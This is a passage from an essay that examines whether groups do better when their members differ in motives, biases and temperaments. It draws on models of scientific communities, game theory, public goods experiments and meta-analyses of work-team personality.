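Like Kitcher's argument, this argument relies on scientists having similar motives, since the priority rule guides their choices only if they generally want credit. It also assumes that once someone has announced a discovery, nobody needs to make it again. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objects that many published findings fail when other scientists repeat the work. A second success is valuable because it suggests that the first was not a fluke, but the rule gives the second team little or no credit.

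Competition may also make the original work worse. *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science* describes a simulation in which successful research habits spread through a population of scientists. When the rewards went to whoever was first, the scientists shifted to smaller samples, which are quicker to collect but less reliable. Rewarding people more for coming second and making each study harder to start both reduced the problem, but large rewards for negative results made samples smaller. So the amount of ambition in science may matter less than how journals and universities reward it.

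### Giving up too soon

For decades, most doctors believed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century, but a 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria living in the stomach, and most of the field gave up on the idea. The study used a stain that does not show these bacteria well. In 1979 Robin Warren saw them with a different stain, and he and Barry Marshall later won a Nobel Prize for showing that they cause most ulcers.

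The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this episode in 2010 to motivate a model in which a community can reach the wrong answer even though nobody behaves badly. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between two methods, one of which works slightly more often. She uses whichever seems better, sees how often it succeeds, and correctly updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from. If early results make the better method look worse, everyone may drop it. They then collect no more evidence about it, so they can't discover the mistake.

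Zollman compared communities in which everyone hears from everyone with communities arranged in a ring, where people hear only from their two neighbours. The rings were more likely to eventually agree on the better method. A misleading result spread slowly through a ring, which left time for someone elsewhere to get a more accurate one.

Stubbornness had a similar effect. When scientists began with very firm beliefs, well-connected communities became more reliable, because one run of misleading results no longer changed everyone's mind. If more doctors had held firmly to the bacterial explanation in 1954, some might have repeated the study with another stain.

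But when scientists were both stubborn and poorly informed, the community often failed to agree even after 10,000 rounds of research. If the people using the worse method never give it up, some patients keep receiving a worse treatment, and research into it keeps using up money and time. Zollman concluded that science needs "transient diversity", meaning disagreement that lasts long enough for people to test the alternatives and then ends.

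Every scientist in Zollman's model follows the same rule for learning, but they start with different opinions and different degrees of confidence in them. A community of equally stubborn people could still keep both methods in use, as long as some of them initially favored each one. Ten scientists with identical beliefs would all start with the same method and, if they shared all their results, would all abandon it together. So the model supports varied opinions and a fairly high level of stubbornness, rather than a mixture of stubborn and flexible people.

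It is less clear how far the benefit of limited communication applies to real science. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) re-examined this benefit, and later modellers read the paper as showing that it appears only when the problem is especially hard, for instance because the methods are almost equally good. The value of transient diversity itself has held up better across different models.

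Even where the effect is real, a good policy may be hard to find. Keeping the results of medical trials from doctors would be unethical, for example. Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, compare several ways to keep scientists working on alternatives and warn that these can also delay agreement on a successful theory. Rolin, Koskinen and colleagues (2023), in their survey *Social and cognitive diversity in science*, report that Wu and O'Connor reject some of these mechanisms as impractical or unethical and favour measures such as funding risky research. Rolin and colleagues also note that companies and political groups can use scientific disagreement to create doubt about well-established results.

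Funding has an advantage over stubbornness here because a funder can stop paying once the answer is clear, while a stubborn scientist may not stop. But people paid to pursue a theory may not work as hard on it as people who believe it, given that sincere dissenters influenced groups more than appointed devil's advocates did. Kitcher's example is Alexander du Toit, who kept developing the theory that continents move when most geologists thought physics had ruled it out. Someone paid to defend the theory might have worked less hard on it.

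### Can biased reasoning help a group?

Scientists may keep an idea alive because they judge the evidence unfairly. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes, and myside bias is the tendency to overrate arguments for one's own position and underrate arguments against it. If these biases help a group learn, they would count as mandevillian virtues.

Nathan Gabriel and Cailin O'Connor tested this in *Can Confirmation Bias Improve Group Learning?* (2024), using a model like Zollman's. The simulated scientists sometimes ignored results that seemed unlikely given their current beliefs. Groups with a moderate bias often did better than unbiased groups, because their members took longer to abandon a method after a few bad results. But groups could split permanently into opposing camps if the bias was strong enough to make members reject all unwelcome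 evidence.

*The Wisdom of the Small Crowd* (2023), by Edoardo Baccini and colleagues, reports a different result from simulations in which people discuss a yes-or-no question and weigh each other's arguments with a myside bias. The bias could help a group reach the right answer, but only if it was stronger on one side of the question than on the other. Small groups were also more likely than large ones to get the answer right.

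In one of the two models, bias helps only when it is unevenly spread, but in Gabriel and O'Connor's model it helps even when everyone is equally biased. This is probably because the evidence comes from different places. Scientists in Gabriel and O'Connor's model learn about a method only while somebody is using it, so anything that stops people from giving up on it too early produces more information. In a discussion, equal bias on both sides may just slow everyone down.

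Uneven bias is also hard to use. Stubbornness tends to help a group if the people who are right are the more stubborn ones, but if we knew who was right, we wouldn't need the discussion. A mild bias that everyone shares doesn't have this problem. But it is still second best, because unbiased scientists could agree to keep testing a method for a fixed number of trials before dropping it.

### Who will find things out for themselves?

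Copying other people's conclusions can be more accurate than doing one's own research. If 11 people each have an independent 52% chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 55% of the time, so someone who copies the majority does better than any of the 11. But if everyone copies, nobody finds anything out, and there is nothing worth copying. Grossman and Stiglitz's puzzle about who would pay for research in financial markets has the same structure.

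*Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* (De Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2021) starts from an existing model of this problem. Some people look for information themselves, while followers ask a sample of others and adopt the majority view. At first, having more followers makes followers more accurate, because they learn from each other's well-informed opinions. Past some point, they mostly copy each other, and the whole group may settle on the wrong answer. If people care only about accuracy, the number of followers grows until following is no better than looking for oneself, and by then almost everyone is a follower.

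The problem gets worse in a version of the model where followers judge their sources by track record and drop the least accurate one. Most followers make the same prediction, so they tend to be right or wrong together. An independent person is sometimes wrong when everyone else is right, and people then stop listening to her. As independent people gradually lose their audience, the followers end up doing little better than tossing a coin.

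De Courson and colleagues add two motives to the model. People want an audience as well as accuracy, and they can develop a taste for original opinions. Independent thinkers then accept being less accurate than followers because more people listen to them. Followers benefit from listening because the independent thinkers' opinions aren't copies of the majority view. The two ways of learning can coexist if independent research is accurate enough and the wish for an audience is moderate. Otherwise, the population usually ends up in a state that is bad for both groups.

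As in Kitcher's model, a slightly embarrassing motive, in this case the desire for attention, sustains a useful minority who do their own research. These people need not have different motives from everyone else. A person who wants both accuracy and attention may do her own research when few others do and copy the majority when many do. People who cared only about the group's accuracy could take turns doing research. Salaries can also support research, roughly as they do in universities and statistical offices.

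### Does diversity trump ability?

The economists Lu Hong and Scott Page made the best-known mathematical argument for mixed groups in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). Their theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability", concerns people who work in relay. One person improves a solution until she gets stuck, the next starts from there, and they continue until nobody can improve it further.

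The theorem's main assumptions are:

- Everyone agrees on how good each solution is, and one solution is the best.
- Nobody makes a solution worse, but nobody can always reach the best solution alone.
- Wherever a solution falls short of the best, at least one type of solver can improve it.
- One type of solver is better on average than every other type.
- A large pool of solvers is drawn at random from these types, so it can contain many copies of each.

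Under these conditions, for some pool and team sizes, a team chosen at random from the pool will do better than a team of the same size made up of the pool's best members.

A small example shows why. Suppose there are ten imperfect solutions. Alice gets stuck at one of them, Bob at three others, and Cass at another three. Alice is the best solver, but two copies of her still get stuck at the same solution. Bob and Cass together always reach the best solution, because whenever one of them is stuck, the other can continue.

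The theorem requires a pool large enough that its best members are all copies of Alice, which biases the comparison against ability. A manager who already had Alice would be unlikely to hire a second Alice for a problem the first can't solve. She could hire Bob instead. Alice and Bob would also always succeed, and their average ability would be higher than Bob and Cass's.

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem's statement needed correcting and that the corrected version is mathematically trivial, since its assumptions almost guarantee the conclusion. Page replied, and *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) disputes his reply. It revises the theorem's assumptions to compare diversity and ability fairly, and derives a theorem called "Ability trumps diversity". The paper also criticises the political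 theorist Hélène Landemore, who used Hong and Page's result to argue that large, diverse groups make good political decisions.

Hong and Page also ran simulations in which solvers searched a ring of 2,000 solutions with random values of up to 100. Each solver used a different set of three step lengths, so the objection about copies doesn't apply here. Random teams of ten averaged about 94.5, compared with 92.6 for teams of the ten best individuals. The best individuals tended to use similar steps, so they got stuck in similar places.

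Thompson thought this showed the benefits of randomness rather than diversity. Daniel Singer disagreed, arguing in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that the random teams did well because their members searched in different ways. Singer seems right, since choosing people at random helps here only because it produces a more varied team.

A more serious limit is that the values on the ring are random, so a solver who does well on one problem has learned little that would help with another. Patrick Grim and colleagues varied the randomness in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They found that teams of the best individuals could beat diverse teams when the problem was smoother, meaning that good solutions lay near other good ones. Most real expertise relies on problems having some structure of this kind.

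The criticism doesn't refute the point that similar people can get stuck in the same places, which is one of the ways variety can pass the replacement test. The same concern applies to teams of similar AI models, which may share their errors. But the theorem assumes that people rank the solutions identically and use different methods, so it doesn't show that teams need varied motives or values.

### When scientists want different things from a theory

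Most of these models leave out Kuhn's suggestion that scientists weigh the virtues of a theory differently. Michelini and Osorio (2025), in *Can Scientific Communities Profit from Evaluative Diversity?*, give photosynthesis research as an example. Justus von Liebig proposed a model of photosynthesis in 1843 to improve crops, and Adolf Baeyer proposed another in 1870 to explain the role of formaldehyde. Later scientists with other aims borrowed parts of earlier models, so people who wanted different things could still learn from each other.

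In their simulation, an approach to a problem consists of ten yes-or-no design choices, and the value of each choice depends on several others. Each of 30 scientists changes one choice at a time and keeps the change if she likes the result better. She also hears about colleagues' approaches and can adopt one. The scientists may score the same approach differently, so success depends on how satisfied each is with her own final approach.

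Scientists with identical standards did best when they communicated little, as in Zollman's model, while those with different standards did best when everyone heard from everyone and also shared the approaches they had tried and rejected. Someone looking for better crops may discard an approach that a colleague studying formaldehyde needs. With this much sharing, a community whose members disagreed about roughly 30% of the elements of their evaluations did better than a community with identical standards, even when the latter communicated in the way that suited it best.

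Communities with uniform standards were ahead for the first 30 or 40 of 150 rounds because they agreed sooner on a good approach. Communities with more varied standards then overtook them. But greater differences in standards made results worse when people shared only their favourite approaches with a few neighbours.

Unlike Kitcher's model, Michelini and Osorio's involves people who want different things. But the benefit of this diversity depends on treating all their standards as legitimate. When Michelini and Osorio instead measured success by a single standard, chosen at random from those in the community and treated as correct, diverse communities never did better than uniform ones, and they did worse the further apart their standards were.

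This is unsurprising, because most of the scientists were then choosing approaches by the wrong standard. The simulation doesn't test a community whose members *search* by different standards but *choose* by a shared one. A team that wants the most accurate climate model could ask some members to look for simple models and others for detailed ones, then adopt whichever model predicts best. The team might get much of the extra exploration without its members really disagreeing about the goal.

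Scientists in any of these communities would still need a reason to report their failures. Describing a rejected approach takes time and usually earns little credit, even if a colleague later builds on it. Michelini and Osorio suggest rewarding scientists for contributing to other people's successes. That would let a community with varied aims benefit from its variety, but the reward would have to differ from the prize for coming first.

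## Does cooperation need harsh people as well as kind ones?

A scientist who reports a failed approach helps her colleagues but puts herself at some disadvantage. Much cooperation works like this, and kind people are easy to exploit because they keep helping others who give nothing back. So a cooperative group seems to need some harsh members to punish the exploiters.

### Too much forgiveness

The philosopher Mandi Astola has argued that wrath can be a mandevillian virtue, a personal vice that benefits a group. Most people would rather not confront somebody who has wronged a third party, because it is unpleasant and sometimes dangerous. A wrathful person does it readily, so the group may behave better than it would without her. On Astola's account, the group can have the virtue of justice partly because of this person's vice. The benefit has to last, so a single outburst that happens to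 help doesn't count.

Astola, Bland and Alfano, in *Some Virtues Become Vices When Too Many People Possess Them*, argue that a trait can be admirable in a person but harm the group, at least when too many members have it. Such a trait is called a mandevillian vice. In their example, a police officer stops a father who is driving his crying children to school and has forgotten his licence. The father is close to tears, so the officer lets him go with a warning. Mercy seems right in this case, but if every officer were always so merciful, drivers would stop taking the rules seriously.

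Astola and colleagues explain both effects by dispositional diversity. Virtuous people tend to think and act alike, so a group of only virtuous people lacks variety. In a mixed group, vindictive people defend the rules, and forgiving people keep one mistake from ending a friendship. Mandeville held that a nation prospers when vice is widespread, but Astola and colleagues want only some people to have the vice, and they think too much of it would harm the group.

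### Must the strict and the lenient be different people?

Part of the argument comes from game theory. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, two players choose again and again whether to cooperate. Suppose each earns 3 in a round if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, she earns 0 and the other earns 5. A "copycat" starts by cooperating and then does whatever her partner did in the previous round. A more forgiving "copykitten" retaliates only after two betrayals in a row.

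If one copycat betrays another by mistake, the other retaliates, the first retaliates for that, and they go on betraying each other in turn, averaging 2.5 each. Copykittens ignore the mistake and keep earning 3. But a cheat can exploit a copykitten by betraying her every second round. He then earns 5 and 3 in turn, an average of 4, while she averages 1.5. Against a copycat, the same cheat averages 2.5, less than the 3 he would earn by cooperating.

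Now suppose the cheat plays many rounds with each of many partners, and a share *q* of them are copykittens. His average is

*4q + 2.5(1 − q) = 2.5 + 1.5q*

He gains by cheating only if this is more than 3, which requires more than a third of his partners to be copykittens. Enough copycats in a population therefore protect its copykittens, as Astola and colleagues suggest.

But they don't compare this mixture with a population of people who are all moderately forgiving. Suppose everyone forgives a single betrayal with probability *f*. The cheat earns 5 in the rounds when he betrays someone and an average of *3f* in the rounds between, so his overall average is

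*(5 + 3f)/2 = 2.5 + 1.5f*

This is the same formula. The average amount of forgiveness determines whether this kind of cheating pays, and the spread makes no difference.

Differences in how forgiving people are do harm after a mistake. If a third of the population are copykittens, the rest are copycats, and people meet at random, four-ninths of pairs consist of two copycats, who can get stuck retaliating against each other. No pair stays stuck for long if everyone instead forgives one betrayal in three.

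We can ask the same question about mercy. If the police let off one driver in ten, perhaps a tenth of officers let everybody off, or perhaps every officer lets off the tenth of drivers with the best excuses. The two policies might deter bad driving about equally well, but the second is fairer because the result depends on the driver's situation rather than on which officer is on duty.

Several readers objected more generally, in the comments on the article, that a truly virtuous person shows mercy only to the right degree, so there can't be too many virtuous people. Astola and colleagues replied that this would be very demanding for individuals, who would have to notice how merciful everyone else is and adjust. Alfano added that research has found character traits hard to change, and that even long programmes make only a small difference.

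This reply is reasonable, but it supports a mixture of vindictive and forgiving people only as a second-best substitute for balanced people, whom nobody knows how to produce. Rules may be a better substitute. Sentencing guidelines, for example, can make a harsh judge and a lenient one reach similar decisions without changing either judge's character.

Astola and colleagues also worry about who would have to do the forgiving. They note that people expect women to forgive more than men, and that Black people in the United States often face pressure to forgive racism. Caste could have a similar effect if members of low castes had to put up with insults that others were free to avenge. The group may benefit from this forgiveness while the burden keeps falling on the same people.

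Citizens can share an unpleasant role, such as jury service, by taking turns, but they can't take turns being forgiving or vindictive by nature. An institution that relies on fixed dispositions therefore has fewer ways to share the burden fairly than one that relies on roles.

### Someone has to go first

When people wait for each other before acting, the variation in their willingness to act can matter more than the average. As in the example of the soldiers, replacing one person in Granovetter's threshold model can determine whether all 100 people act or only one does.

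The model applies equally to people who might stand up to a wrongdoer. Suppose 100 villagers know that a neighbour is stealing firewood from a protected forest. Each will confront him if enough others do. Let *r(t)* be the share of villagers who have joined in by step *t*, and let *F(x)* be the share whose threshold is *x* or less. Then

*r(t + 1) = F(r(t))*

and the process stops when the two sides are equal.

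Granovetter calculated what happens when people's thresholds for acting follow a bell curve with an average of 25. About six people act if the standard deviation is just below 12.2, but nearly everyone does if it is just above. If the spread keeps growing, the number falls towards 50, because more and more people have thresholds too high to be reached. Many arguments for variety lack a comparison like this one, which holds the average at 25 and shows that changing the spread alone can have a very large effect.

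As with the soldiers, though, a hundred people who would each act alone would be more reliable than any mixture. Granovetter calculated that if we draw a crowd of 100 at random from a large population with evenly spread thresholds, there is a 37% chance that nobody will act first and a further 14% chance that one person will act and nobody will follow.

Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, questioned the assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. They drew random crowds of 100 from Granovetter's bell curve of thresholds at the critical spread of 12.2. When people followed their thresholds exactly, only a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation. When people sometimes acted too early or held back too long, the crowds reliably reached it within about 25 steps.

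So a group may not need a permanently bold member. A cautious villager who loses her temper once can start things off just as well. This worked much less reliably in groups of ten, which had fewer chances for someone to act out of character, so a small group may depend more on having someone who is always bold.

### Giving when others give

Laboratory experiments can measure how many people are kind, and under what conditions. In a public goods game, each player can keep money or pay into a common fund that benefits everyone. A conditional cooperator contributes if enough others do, while a free rider keeps everything.

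Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or put into a shared fund. Each token in the fund paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole received 1.6. Participants stated how much they would give for each possible average contribution by the others, from 0 to 20. They played only once, so nobody had a reputation to protect.

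Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators and 13 were free riders who would give nothing no matter what the others did. Another six gave more as the others gave more, until the others' average reached about 10 tokens, and then gave less. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns. *What Drives Conditional Cooperation in Public Good Games* reports that later researchers have replicated the findings.

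Mixing people who match what others give with people who give nothing is bad for the group. Suppose three people always give what the other members gave on average in the previous round, and a fourth gives nothing. If the three start at 12 tokens each, they see an average of 8, so they give 8 in the next round and about 5 in the one after. If all four matched the others and started at 12, they would stay at 12.

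We can also hold the average constant. The three matchers give 100% of what others gave and the free rider gives 0%, so the average is 75%. If all four people instead gave 75% of what the others gave, contributions would still fall, but more slowly:

| Round | Total given, three matchers and a free rider | Total given, four people who give 75% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 |
| 2 | 24 | 27 |
| 3 | 16 | 20 |

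Real groups resemble both columns. Fischbacher and colleagues found that most conditional cooperators would give somewhat less than others did, enough to make contributions fall even without free riders. Fischbacher and Gächter (2009) later concluded in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding* that this wish to give slightly less, rather than differences between people, causes the decline. Their results support having more generous people but give no reason to want a mixture.

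### Choosing to live with punishment

Punishment can stop this decline. Özgür Gürerk, Bernd Irlenbusch and Bettina Rockenbach (2006) let 84 people choose between two versions of the game in each of 30 rounds. In one version, players could pay a token to take three from another player or to give another player one. In the other, they could do neither. According to their summary, quoted by Giberson in *Punish or Perish?*, people were reluctant at first but gradually all moved to the version with sanctions.

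Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The results met every criterion they had set in advance in five of the cities, but not in Oxford or Warsaw. These are some of the averages from the final round, in tokens:

| Experiment | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Profit with sanctions | Profit without sanctions |
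|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 93% | 19.3 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

Punishment is most profitable when people rarely have to use it. Each player started the final round with 40 tokens, and every token put in the fund produced a net gain of 0.6. With the same contributions but no punishment, average profit in the original study would have been about 51.6 tokens, so punishment in that round cost almost nothing. In Warsaw, profit would have been about 50.8, so punishment cost each player roughly 5 tokens. In Oxford, it cost about 6.

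Everyone who chose sanctions in these experiments could both contribute and punish, so the results don't show that a group needs both harsh and kind people. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (1999) found that people punish free riders even when this costs them money and brings no material benefit. The punishers were mostly people who cooperated, and Fehr and Gächter thought they were angry at being exploited. A group of copies of one such person would have both the generosity and the threat of punishment.

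One could reply that punishing is a burden like any other, so it helps if a few people don't mind doing it. This repeats the argument about dirty jobs and has the same limits. A group can also pay someone to punish, or elect a judge, and then most members don't need to be harsh.

Harsh people do not always protect kind ones, so their effect on cooperation depends on whom they punish. For *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran public goods experiments in 16 places around the world and found that people often punished those who had contributed generously. In some places this was common enough to cancel the benefit of having punishment. Such punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms against things like tax evasion.

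Devesh Rustagi, Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld (2010) found similar evidence outside the laboratory when they studied 49 groups of villagers who managed forests together in Ethiopia. They used an experiment to identify the conditional cooperators in each group, asked how much time people spent patrolling the forest, and measured the forest's condition. Groups with a larger share of conditional cooperators had healthier forests. One of the main reasons was that conditional cooperators gave up time to watch for people who broke the rules.

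This again supports having more cooperators, who also did the policing. Villagers weren't randomly assigned to groups, so the study doesn't show how much of the difference the cooperators caused. But a defender of mixed groups would need evidence that a forest does better when cooperators share it with a few people of another kind, and this study provides none.

### A stable mixture can be a bad one

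Harsh and kind people often live together, but that doesn't mean the mixture is good for them. The hawk-dove game, which the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced in 1973, shows why.

Two animals want the same piece of food, which is worth 4. A hawk fights for it, and a dove shares it with another dove but retreats from a hawk. When two hawks fight, one gets the food and the other suffers an injury worth −10, so each can expect (4 − 10)/2, or −3.

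| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| Hawk earns | −3 | 4 |
| Dove earns | 0 | 2 |

If everyone is a dove, a single hawk earns 4 while the doves earn 2, so hawks become more common. If there are too many hawks, they mostly injure each other and doves do better. The population settles at 40% hawks, where a hawk earns 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2 and a dove earns 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so neither type has an advantage.

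But if everyone were a dove, each would earn 2. In general, if a share *p* of the population are hawks, the average is

*2 − 5p²*

Every additional hawk makes the population worse off on average. The mixture persists because being a hawk pays the individual when hawks are rare.

A population can be stable without different kinds of animal. If each animal fights 40% of the time, the average is also 1.2, and counting fights wouldn't distinguish this population from a mixed one.

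A simple convention does better than either arrangement. Suppose whoever finds the food first fights to keep it, and the newcomer always retreats. If each animal is the finder half the time, it earns 4 in those encounters and 0 in the rest, an average of 2. Nobody gains by breaking the rule, because a newcomer who fights can expect −3 instead of 0. The average payoff is the same as in a population of doves, but here identical animals take different roles. The animals must still be willing to fight, so the convention doesn't support the case for universal meekness.

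The game matters for Astola and colleagues because they appeal to evolutionarily stable strategies. A mixture of vindictive and forgiving people may last without being beneficial, so they would have to compare it with the alternatives to show that it is. They recognise this problem when they warn that stability can make unfair divisions of labour hard to remove.

### When rules for bad people make people worse

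If people vary in honesty, it seems prudent to design rules for the least honest. David Hume advised anyone designing a government to suppose that every man is a knave, even though he thought this was false. The Swiss economist Bruno Frey replied in *A Constitution for Knaves Crowds Out Civic Virtues* (1997) that people treated as knaves may start to behave that way.

Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee had surveyed residents of the Swiss village of Wolfenschiessen, a possible site for a nuclear waste store. About 51% said they would accept it. When the researchers asked whether they would accept it in return for yearly compensation, only about 25% agreed. The offer seems to have led some residents to see accepting the store as a bad deal rather than a civic duty.

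Fines can have a similar effect. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied ten day-care centres in Haifa, some of which began to fine parents for picking up their children late. Late pickups roughly doubled at those centres and stayed high after the centres abolished the fine. Parents apparently began to think of the teacher's time as something they could buy.

The economist Samuel Bowles discussed many such cases in a 2008 article in *Science* and in *The Moral Economy* (2016). In one, the Boston fire department replaced unlimited sick leave with a limit of 15 days a year and threatened to cut the pay of anyone who exceeded it. Ten times as many firefighters called in sick over Christmas and New Year as in the previous year.

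These results matter for any argument that kind people need harsh ones to protect them. If harsh treatment makes people more selfish, it helps create the selfishness that seems to justify it. Someone who studied Boston's firefighters only after the change might have concluded that they needed strict supervision, even though they had managed without it before.

But sanctions succeeded in the public goods experiments, so punishment doesn't always have this effect. This may be because participants had chosen to live with sanctions, and the penalties came from people who had contributed themselves. A fine from a neighbour who does her share is easier to see as disapproval than as a fee for not contributing. Bowles likewise thought that incentives could work alongside good motives if people understood the moral purpose of the incentives. He cited Ireland's tax on plastic bags, which followed a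 publicity campaign and reduced their use by over 90%.

So rules that assume the worst of everyone may be a mistake even where a few people are untrustworthy. An alternative is to trust people at first and punish only those who repeatedly abuse that trust, as tax authorities do when they audit people with suspicious returns more often than others. This doesn't require harsh people, since a kind official can follow the same procedure.

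### Should everyone be kinder?

The debate over moral enhancement is about what would happen if we could change people's dispositions directly. Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued in *Unfit for the Future* (2012) that modern technology allows a few people to do enormous harm, so we should look for drugs or genetic changes that would make people more altruistic and just.

In *Cognitive Diversity and Moral Enhancement* (2015), Chris Gyngell and Simon Easteal worry that a treatment that moved everyone towards one moral ideal could make each person better but the group worse, because groups benefit from members who think and feel differently. This is the worry about mandevillian vices applied to a whole population.

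Loss of variety is a good objection to some treatments, but making people kinder needn't make them more alike. Suppose we could score altruism from 1 to 10, and a drug raised everyone who scored below 8 by two points. Most of the differences between people would remain. A treatment could also help only those at the bottom of the scale. That would reduce the variation, but it is hard to see what a society would lose if nobody enjoyed cruelty.

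A group of altruists also has less need of harsh members, so a treatment that turned free riders into cooperators would leave vindictive people with far fewer cheats to punish. Having too few people willing to punish would be most dangerous during the change, or if some people refused the treatment, because a single cheat does very well among people who always forgive. A treatment that made people more willing both to cooperate and to confront cheats would therefore be safer than one that only made them gentle.

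The worry about uniformity is stronger when we don't know which values are right. In *Direct vs. Indirect Moral Enhancement* (2015), G. Owen Schaefer distinguished treatments that instil particular moral views or motives from those that help people reason better about morality. He objected to widespread use of the first kind because it could suppress disagreement, which people need to discover their moral mistakes. Better reasoning might still lead people to agree, but they would have had the chance to hear objections first.

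## Do groups with more varied personalities perform better?

Psychologists have tested this by measuring work team members' personalities and comparing the teams' results. Most use the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness (being gentle and cooperative), conscientiousness (being organised and self-disciplined), emotional stability and openness to experience.

### Averages and spread in work teams

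Peeters, van Tuijl and colleagues (2006), in *Personality and Team Performance*, pooled the results of earlier studies and treated a team's average on each trait separately from its spread. Supervisors or instructors had rated most of the teams. The results are correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship:

| Correlation with performance | All teams | Professional teams | Student teams |
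|---|---|---|---|
| Average agreeableness | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Average conscientiousness | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Spread of agreeableness | −0.12 | −0.13 | −0.08 |
| Spread of conscientiousness | −0.24 | −0.21 | −0.22 |

Teams did better when their members were more agreeable and conscientious, and worse when members differed more on these traits. Variation in the other three traits made no clear difference across all teams. Peeters and colleagues had expected a mixture of extraverts and introverts to help, because a team of extraverts may fight over who leads. But the correlation between variation in extraversion and team performance was only 0.06 and could easily have been due to chance.

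These figures don't quite compare Aston with Barton, the two imaginary towns with equal average greed and different spreads. Teams with a high average also tended to have a small spread, with a correlation of −0.36 for agreeableness and −0.22 for conscientiousness, so some of the apparent harm from variety may really come from a low average. If *r_s* is the correlation of spread with performance, *r_a* that of the average with performance, and *r_as* that of the average with the spread, the link between spread and performance at a fixed average is

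*(r_s − r_a × r_as) / (1 − r_as²)*

This shrinks the link from −0.12 to about −0.04 for agreeableness, but only from −0.24 to about −0.21 for conscientiousness. The calculation is rough because the correlations come from different sets of studies, but it suggests that variety hurts performance mainly when some people work carefully and others don't. A likely reason is that the careful members end up redoing the others' work or resenting them.

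Even this result is uncertain, because the figures for spread come from only six samples with 332 teams in total. *The Relationship Between Team Deep-Level Diversity and Team Performance* (Triana and colleagues, 2021) reports that another meta-analysis, by Bell, found correlations between −0.03 and 0.03 for the spread of personality traits. Triana and colleagues' own estimate, which combines differences in personality, values and culture, was −0.01.

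The largest recent review, *The relationship between team diversity and team performance* (Wallrich, Opara and colleagues, 2024), covered 2,638 results from 615 reports on many kinds of diversity, including age, education and job experience. The average correlation between diversity and performance was 0.024. It was slightly higher in research and development teams, at 0.058, but still tiny. For personality, the evidence was too imprecise to say whether the link was large enough to matter.

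Although the average correlation is near zero, Wallrich and colleagues estimated that 80% of true correlations lie between about −0.17 and 0.21, so variety may help some teams and hurt others. They could explain little of this variation, so it is hard to advise a manager about a particular team.

Differences in values seem to cause more friction than differences in personality. In Triana and colleagues' data, teams with more varied values communicated and cooperated less well (a correlation of −0.33), while the correlation for personality was 0.03. This matters to anyone who argues from "people should have different temperaments" to "people should want different things". Still, friction doesn't always make teams perform worse. Wallrich and colleagues found no significant link between diversity of values and performance.

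*The paradox of team conflict revisited*, another meta-analysis, found that teams with more conflict performed worse, even when the conflict was about the task rather than personalities. This may still be compatible with the laboratory experiments in which a sincere dissenter improved a group's thinking. Failing teams have more to argue about, so poor performance may cause some of the conflict. The experiments also involved a single disagreement before a decision rather than months of arguing.

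Almost all of this evidence is correlational. An exception is Hancock and Hill's *The Effect of Teammate Personality on Team Production*, which studied a university statistics course that randomly assigned students to teams of three. The teams worked together for about a month and then took a test jointly. Raising teammates' conscientiousness by one standard deviation improved the team's score by about 3% of a standard deviation. More agreeable teammates brought no benefit. The experiment slightly supports having more conscientious people, but it doesn't test whether a varied team would do better than a uniform team with the same average.

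### The least agreeable member

A team's performance may depend less on its members' average agreeableness than on its least agreeable member. In *Deep-level composition variables as predictors of team performance*, Bell (2007) found that this member's agreeableness strongly predicted performance in real workplaces. In laboratory studies, the links between personality and performance were negligible, perhaps because people can tolerate a difficult teammate for a short time.

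If a team's worst member limits its performance, variety is harmful almost by definition. A team whose members score 6, 6, 6 and 6 for agreeableness has the same average as one whose members score 7, 7, 7 and 3, but the second team's lowest score is 3. More generally, if scores follow a bell curve, the lowest score among four people is on average about one standard deviation below the mean, so doubling the standard deviation doubles that gap. The assembly team in Grossman and Maggi's model has the same problem with uneven talent.

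This doesn't fit well with the idea that groups benefit from a few harsh members. But agreeableness isn't the opposite of vindictiveness, and the best team may depend on the task. *Team Personality Composition* (Cangialosi and Odoardi, 2025) studied 82 teams in three Italian organisations and identified three combinations of traits associated with high innovation, one of which included low agreeableness. That could mean that blunt people help when a team needs new ideas, but 82 teams are too few to establish it.

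Qu (2024), in *Deep-level team composition predicting team processes and effectiveness*, found that cognitive ability predicted performance better than the Big Five personality traits did. Qu suggested that organisations help existing teams work together rather than try to assemble ideal ones.

### From teams to whole institutions

The teams that Peeters and colleagues reviewed had about five members on average. An institution contains many teams, and it can be varied even if each team is uniform. A hospital, for example, might have cautious people in its pharmacy and bold people in its emergency department. If mixing them within a department causes trouble, a study that compares teams will find that variety hurts performance. But the hospital might do even worse if it staffed both departments with only cautious people.

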